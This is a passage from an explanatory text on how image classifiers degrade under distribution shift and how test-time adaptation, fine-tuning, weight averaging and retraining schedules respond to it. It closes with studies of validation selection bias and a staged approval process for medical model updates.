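Once deployed, the network normally keeps the feature means (μ) and standard deviations (σ) computed from its training images. Fog lowers an image's contrast and shifts many features at once, so the later layers receive values outside the range they were trained on.

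Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, estimated the statistics again from live images. With a batch of n images, they mixed the old and new values:

μ = [N/(N + n)] × μ_train + [n/(N + n)] × μ_live,

σ² = [N/(N + n)] × σ²_train + [n/(N + n)] × σ²_live.

N sets the weight of the training statistics, measured in images. With N = 16, a batch of eight live images gets a third of the total weight. A large N protects against noisy estimates from small batches, and N = 0 discards the training statistics.

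On ImageNet-C, a set of digitally corrupted images, the adaptation method tested by Schneider and colleagues lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7 to 62.2. Retraining the same network on repainted images lowered it to 69.3, and combining the two methods lowered it to 59.5. Adapting the ordinary network with eight live images lowered its error to 65.0, and using one image lowered it to 71.4. Most of the benefit came within 32 to 64 images. All 25 network designs tested from a public software library improved, often by about 10 points.

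The gain depends on the live images having something in common, as ResNet-50's accuracy on four tests shows:

| Test images | Training statistics (%) | Live statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged, one kind and strength at a time | 39.2 | 50.7 |
| Damaged, all kinds mixed together | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| ObjectNet | 21.8 | 24.0 |

When the team shuffled the kinds of damage, the benefit almost disappeared, because one mean can't correct for fog and noise at once. A camera in a sandstorm resembles the first row, while the upload app resembles the second because its pictures come from thousands of phones. The app's developers could still try keeping separate statistics for each phone model.

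Replacing the stored normalisation statistics didn't help on ImageNetV2, and the error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues infer that damaged images still contain the features the network relies on, only shifted and rescaled, whereas on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet the network relies on the wrong features. Two networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images didn't improve either, and the larger one got slightly worse. Many newer networks, including CLIP's vision transformers, normalise each image separately, so they have no stored statistics to replace.

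Live statistics can also mislead when the classes are unbalanced. If a batch contains only bananas, the mean of a feature that responds to yellow will be high because of the fruit, and subtracting that mean removes part of the evidence for "banana".

### Lowering the entropy of predictions

Test-time adaptation goes a step further and trains the network during use. Tent, the best-known method, starts from the entropy of a prediction,

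H = −[p₁ ln(p₁) + p₂ ln(p₂) + …],

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the class scores. Scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, while scores of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 have an entropy of 0.38. After each batch of live images, Tent slightly adjusts the scale and offset that the normalisation layers apply to each feature, in the direction that lowers the average entropy. It needs no labels, because entropy depends only on the network's own scores.

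Adapting a network by lowering its entropy relies on confident answers being right more often. In tests on CLIP, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's average entropy and its accuracy. But a network can also lower its entropy by giving higher scores to its wrong answers. In the extreme case, a network that labels every picture "banana" with a score of 1 has an entropy of zero.

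A related method, TPT, also lowers entropy. It adjusts the text prompt that CLIP uses for the classes and normally restores the original prompt after every image. Huang and colleagues let the changes accumulate instead. Accuracy was good over the first 500 images, fell below 10% within 2,000 and ended near 3%. Resetting the prompt periodically slowed the decline, and more frequent resets worked better. Early mistakes change the prompt, the changed prompt produces more mistakes, and the method then trains on those too.

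Unbalanced classes are a second danger. If live images arrive one class at a time, the network can reduce its entropy by favouring the current class. Huang and colleagues describe severe collapse as common when ordinary classifiers adapt to such streams, but the CLIP methods they tested stayed fairly stable. A primary school that uploads 200 drawings of fruit in one morning could cause this problem for an ordinary classifier that adapts continuously.

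### What adaptation adds to CLIP

Developers of adaptation methods for CLIP usually report gains, but they use different code and settings. In 2026, Huang and colleagues ran more than 20 methods in one program on the same small CLIP model. The table shows results for some of these methods. The natural column gives the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A. The specialised column gives the average over ten datasets on subjects such as aircraft, flowers and satellite images.

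| Method | What it changes during use | Natural (%) | Specialised (%) | Damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, using selected images | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |
| TPS | The text vector of each class | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta | A running record of earlier predictions | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
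| ZERO | Nothing; votes over altered copies of the image | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |

No method was best in every test. Adjusting the normalisation layers helped most with damaged images, which is consistent with the results of Schneider and colleagues. Keeping a record of the live stream helped most on specialised subjects, where CLIP's class descriptions fit poorly and earlier images give some idea of what each class looks like. Some methods did serious harm, and two of them cut accuracy on damaged images from 25.5% to below 5%.

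The controls show that heavier training during use contributes little. Raising TPT's training steps from 1 to 20 per image increased its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took 15 times as long. With a single step, giving TPT more altered copies of each image added 3.8 points, nearly as much. Discarding the copies for which CLIP's predictions were uncertain added about another 3 points. ZERO uses altered copies without training and beat TPT on the natural datasets, 60.9% to 59.9%. The remaining gains therefore come mainly from using more evidence about each image or storing information from earlier ones. Small changes to the class vectors still seem worthwhile, since TPS beat ZERO by 2 points.

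Much of the improvement is a general gain in accuracy that also appears without shift. TPS raised average accuracy on the natural datasets by 5.8 points, but it also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 3.6, so the gap narrowed by only 2.2 points. OnZeta widened the gap. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but most of the original loss from shift remains. On sketches, the best of these methods raised the small CLIP model's accuracy from 46% to 52%, while the large CLIP model in the 2021 banana comparison reached 60% without adaptation.

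Choosing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is another practical problem. Accuracy differed between the best and worst rates by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS, and an operator without labels can't tell which rate is best. Computing time varies even more. Most methods that don't change the model's parameters took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per image, TPT took 0.35 seconds, and a method that generates new pictures for each upload took 21 seconds.

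When live images arrived one class at a time, most methods did no better than unadapted CLIP. Two methods that process a whole batch together benefited from this ordering and reached 54% and 71% accuracy in the most extreme test. Because they need a batch of images, they suit a photo archive better than an app whose users expect an immediate answer.

### Fine-tuning on labelled live images

An operator with a few labelled live images can start by moving a threshold, as the vendor of the Scottish mammography classifier did. Fine-tuning trains the classifier further on the new images. It can correct for concept shift as well as covariate shift, since the labels give the current correct answers.

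Fine-tuning often raises accuracy on the new images but lowers it on images from other sources, as CLIP's developers found when they fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet. Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on the mix of images the deployed model receives. Suppose that fine-tuning on children's drawings raises the upload app's accuracy on drawings by 30 points and lowers it on photographs by 5. When drawings make up 30% of uploads, overall accuracy rises by 0.30 × 30 − 0.70 × 5 = 5.5 points. If drawings fall to 5% of uploads during the school holidays, the fine-tuned model's overall accuracy is 3.25 points lower than the old model's.

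WiSE-FT, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces this cost by averaging the parameters of the old and fine-tuned models:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new.

Averaging the weights of the old and new models produces a single network of the same size, so it takes no longer to run. The coefficient α sets the new model's share of the average, from 0 (only the old model) to 1 (only the new one). For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, intermediate values of α kept fine-tuning's gain on ImageNet and did better than the fine-tuned model on the shifted datasets.

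If only the last, linear layer has changed, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' class scores before they become probabilities. A drawing that the old model classifies correctly by a wide margin can then keep its label even if the new model slightly favours another class. This equivalence does not hold when deeper layers have changed, and averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless model. The method therefore depends on the new model having started from the old one and stayed fairly close to it. Choosing α also requires labelled images from every source that matters. If the app's developers chose it using drawings alone, the value might work badly on photographs.

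### When to retrain and on which images

Retraining on a schedule suits gradual drift. The best interval balances the cost of an update against the cost of an ageing model. Suppose that an update costs C, and that each month of age adds b to the monthly cost of mistakes. With updates every T months, the average monthly cost is

C/T + bT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C/b). If the upload app receives a million pictures a month, loses half a percentage point of accuracy with each month of age and loses one cent on every wrong answer, b is $50. An update that costs $3,600, including labels and testing, is then worth making every 12 months. If accuracy fell four times as fast, the best interval would be six months.

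Only the loss that retraining can recover belongs in b. For one of the yearbook models, retraining could recover about 9 of the 22 points lost, because the later portraits were also harder to classify.

Retraining on a fixed schedule works poorly when drift is abrupt. A mammography classifier retrained yearly could spend most of a year with the wrong threshold after a software update, so the operator also needs a drift alarm. Since many alarms are false or concern harmless changes, checking each one by labelling a few hundred live images usually takes less work than retraining every time.

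Developers also have to decide how much old data to keep. Holzinger and Colletti trained each of their yearbook models on all portraits up to its cutoff, which they regard as realistic and as the way to get the best model available at each date. They did not study when to retrain, how much data to use or what retraining costs, and left those questions to other work such as Modyn, a platform for managing models that are retrained on growing datasets. Modyn's tests on the same portraits also showed accuracy falling as the gap between training and test years grew.

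Retraining on all past data is reasonable under covariate shift, because the old labels are still right. Under concept shift, the old labels can do harm. Suppose an upload app has collected plantain pictures at a steady rate for 24 months, all labelled "banana", when its operator moves plantains to "other fruit". If the developers keep all the data, the new label takes another 24 months to become the more common one for plantains. If they train on only the most recent 12 months, it takes six, but a class with three uploads a month then has only 36 training images. Relabelling the old plantain pictures solves the problem immediately and keeps the rest of the data.

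### Why an update needs a fresh test

Developers usually compare several training sets, settings and values of α, then pick the candidate with the highest score. Suppose they test 20 candidates on 2,000 labelled images, and none is better than the current model. If each candidate is right where the current model is wrong, or the reverse, on 6% of the images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.06/2,000), or 0.55 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about one point better on average, but this gain would not appear on a new set of test images.

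Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often an update that raises a model's validation score fails to improve it on new data. The tests covered five collections of datasets, each with reserved data that played no part in choosing the update. Of the updates with a higher validation score, 12.5% to 25.6% were no better than the old model on the reserved data. This share was 38% to 64% when the validation gain was half a point or less, and 4% or less when the gain was above two points.

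Sunaryono's procedure divides the labelled data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This strict rule lowered the share of useless updates to 1.7% or less, but it also rejects some small, real improvements. The tests mainly used models for tabular data, so the percentages may differ for image classifiers, but the bias from choosing the highest-scoring update doesn't depend on the kind of data.

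For a shifted classifier, the fresh images also have to reflect the current mix of uploads.

### Deciding whether to release a medical update

Medical regulators have begun to allow some updates without a new application. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in August 2025, a manufacturer can describe planned changes and the tests they must pass in advance. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, proposed a way to make each decision. The team, based at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, sorts every new version into one of four categories:

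- *Approval* means that the version passes every check.
- *Conditional approval* allows release with closer monitoring, for example after minor drift.
- *Clinical review* sends a borderline version to human experts.
- *Rejection* blocks a version that falls below a safety limit.

The system has a separate alarm for the model already in use, so it can approve an update and warn about the current model at the same time.

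The imaging test used a network that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans, a different task from classification but one subject to the same kinds of shift. The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that both the network and the experts marked, divided by the sum of the volumes each marked. A perfect outline scores 1. The researchers reserved 200 patients scanned after treatment as a fixed test set. They trained the first version on 200 other post-treatment patients and added more in batches until they had used all 1,150. Then they began adding 1,251 patients scanned before surgery. They tested the current version on each new batch before adding that batch to the training data.

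The test used only approval, rejection and the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues switched off the two middle categories because they reasoned that a model for planning treatment is either good enough or not. They rejected any version that scored below 0.676 on the fixed test, or below the last approved version.

| Version | Training patients | Score on fixed test | Score on incoming batch | Decision |
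|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.646 | 0.694 | Reject |
| 2 | 400 | 0.673 | 0.748 | Reject |
| 3 | 600 | 0.690 | 0.745 | Approve, with alarm |
| 4 | 800 | 0.700 | 0.758 | Approve |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.725 | 0.735 | Approve, with alarm |
| 6 | 1,150 | 0.726 | 0.836 | Approve |
| 7 | 1,350 | 0.742 | 0.892 | Approve |
| 8 | 1,550 | 0.723 | 0.910 | Reject |
| 9 | 1,750 | 0.714 | 0.900 | Reject, with alarm |
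| 10 | 1,950 | 0.706 | 0.904 | Reject |
| 11 | 2,150 | 0.707 | 0.931 | Reject |
| 12 | 2,401 | 0.698 | – | Reject |

The network improved slightly on the fixed test with the first 200 patients scanned before surgery. After that, it got worse at outlining tumours in treated patients as untreated patients made up more of its training data, while its scores on incoming scans stayed at 0.90 or higher. An operator who checked only the incoming scans would have released every version. In this trial, retraining on all the data so far did not produce the best model for the original patients.

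Whether the rejections were right depends on the future mix of treated and untreated patients. Version 7 scored 0.742 on treated patients and 0.892 on incoming untreated ones, while version 11 scored 0.707 and 0.931. A hospital with equal numbers of both would average about 0.82 with either version. With 80% untreated patients, version 11 would do better, at 0.886 against 0.862. This comparison is rough because the two versions were tested on different incoming batches, but a fixed test set of only treated patients can't be used to detect such an advantage.

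The alarm did less well than the fixed test. It went off whenever the average score fell from one batch to the next, so a drop from 0.748 to 0.745 triggered it at version 3. With 200 patients and the spread in scores that the team reports, the standard error of each average is about 0.02, so a drop of 0.003 is well within sampling error. The one large shift came at version 6, when the data began to include patients scanned before surgery. It raised the score, so the alarm did not go off.

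Some of the rejections are uncertain for the same reason. Version 8 scored 0.019 below version 7, about one standard error. Both versions outlined tumours in the same 200 patients, which makes the comparison more precise than the standard error suggests, but the rule used no confidence interval. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for small samples in real use. They present the study as a demonstration of the decision process rather than a clinical evaluation, and did not measure the computing, storage and staff time it would require.

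All four categories appeared only in a second test, where the model predicted sepsis from hospital records instead of images. One version detected 70.2% of cases, too far below the reference of 72.3%, and went to clinical review. The next version detected 69.7% but received approval, along with an alarm about the model in use. The team found in its own analysis that simpler rules without the alarm would have sent that version to review as well.

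Using the same 200 patients for every decision also brings back the problem that Sunaryono measured. All later versions were judged against version 7 because it had the highest score so far, but part of that score may have been luck. If so, an equally good successor would have a less than even chance of matching it on the fixed test, even though the two might score the same on new patients.
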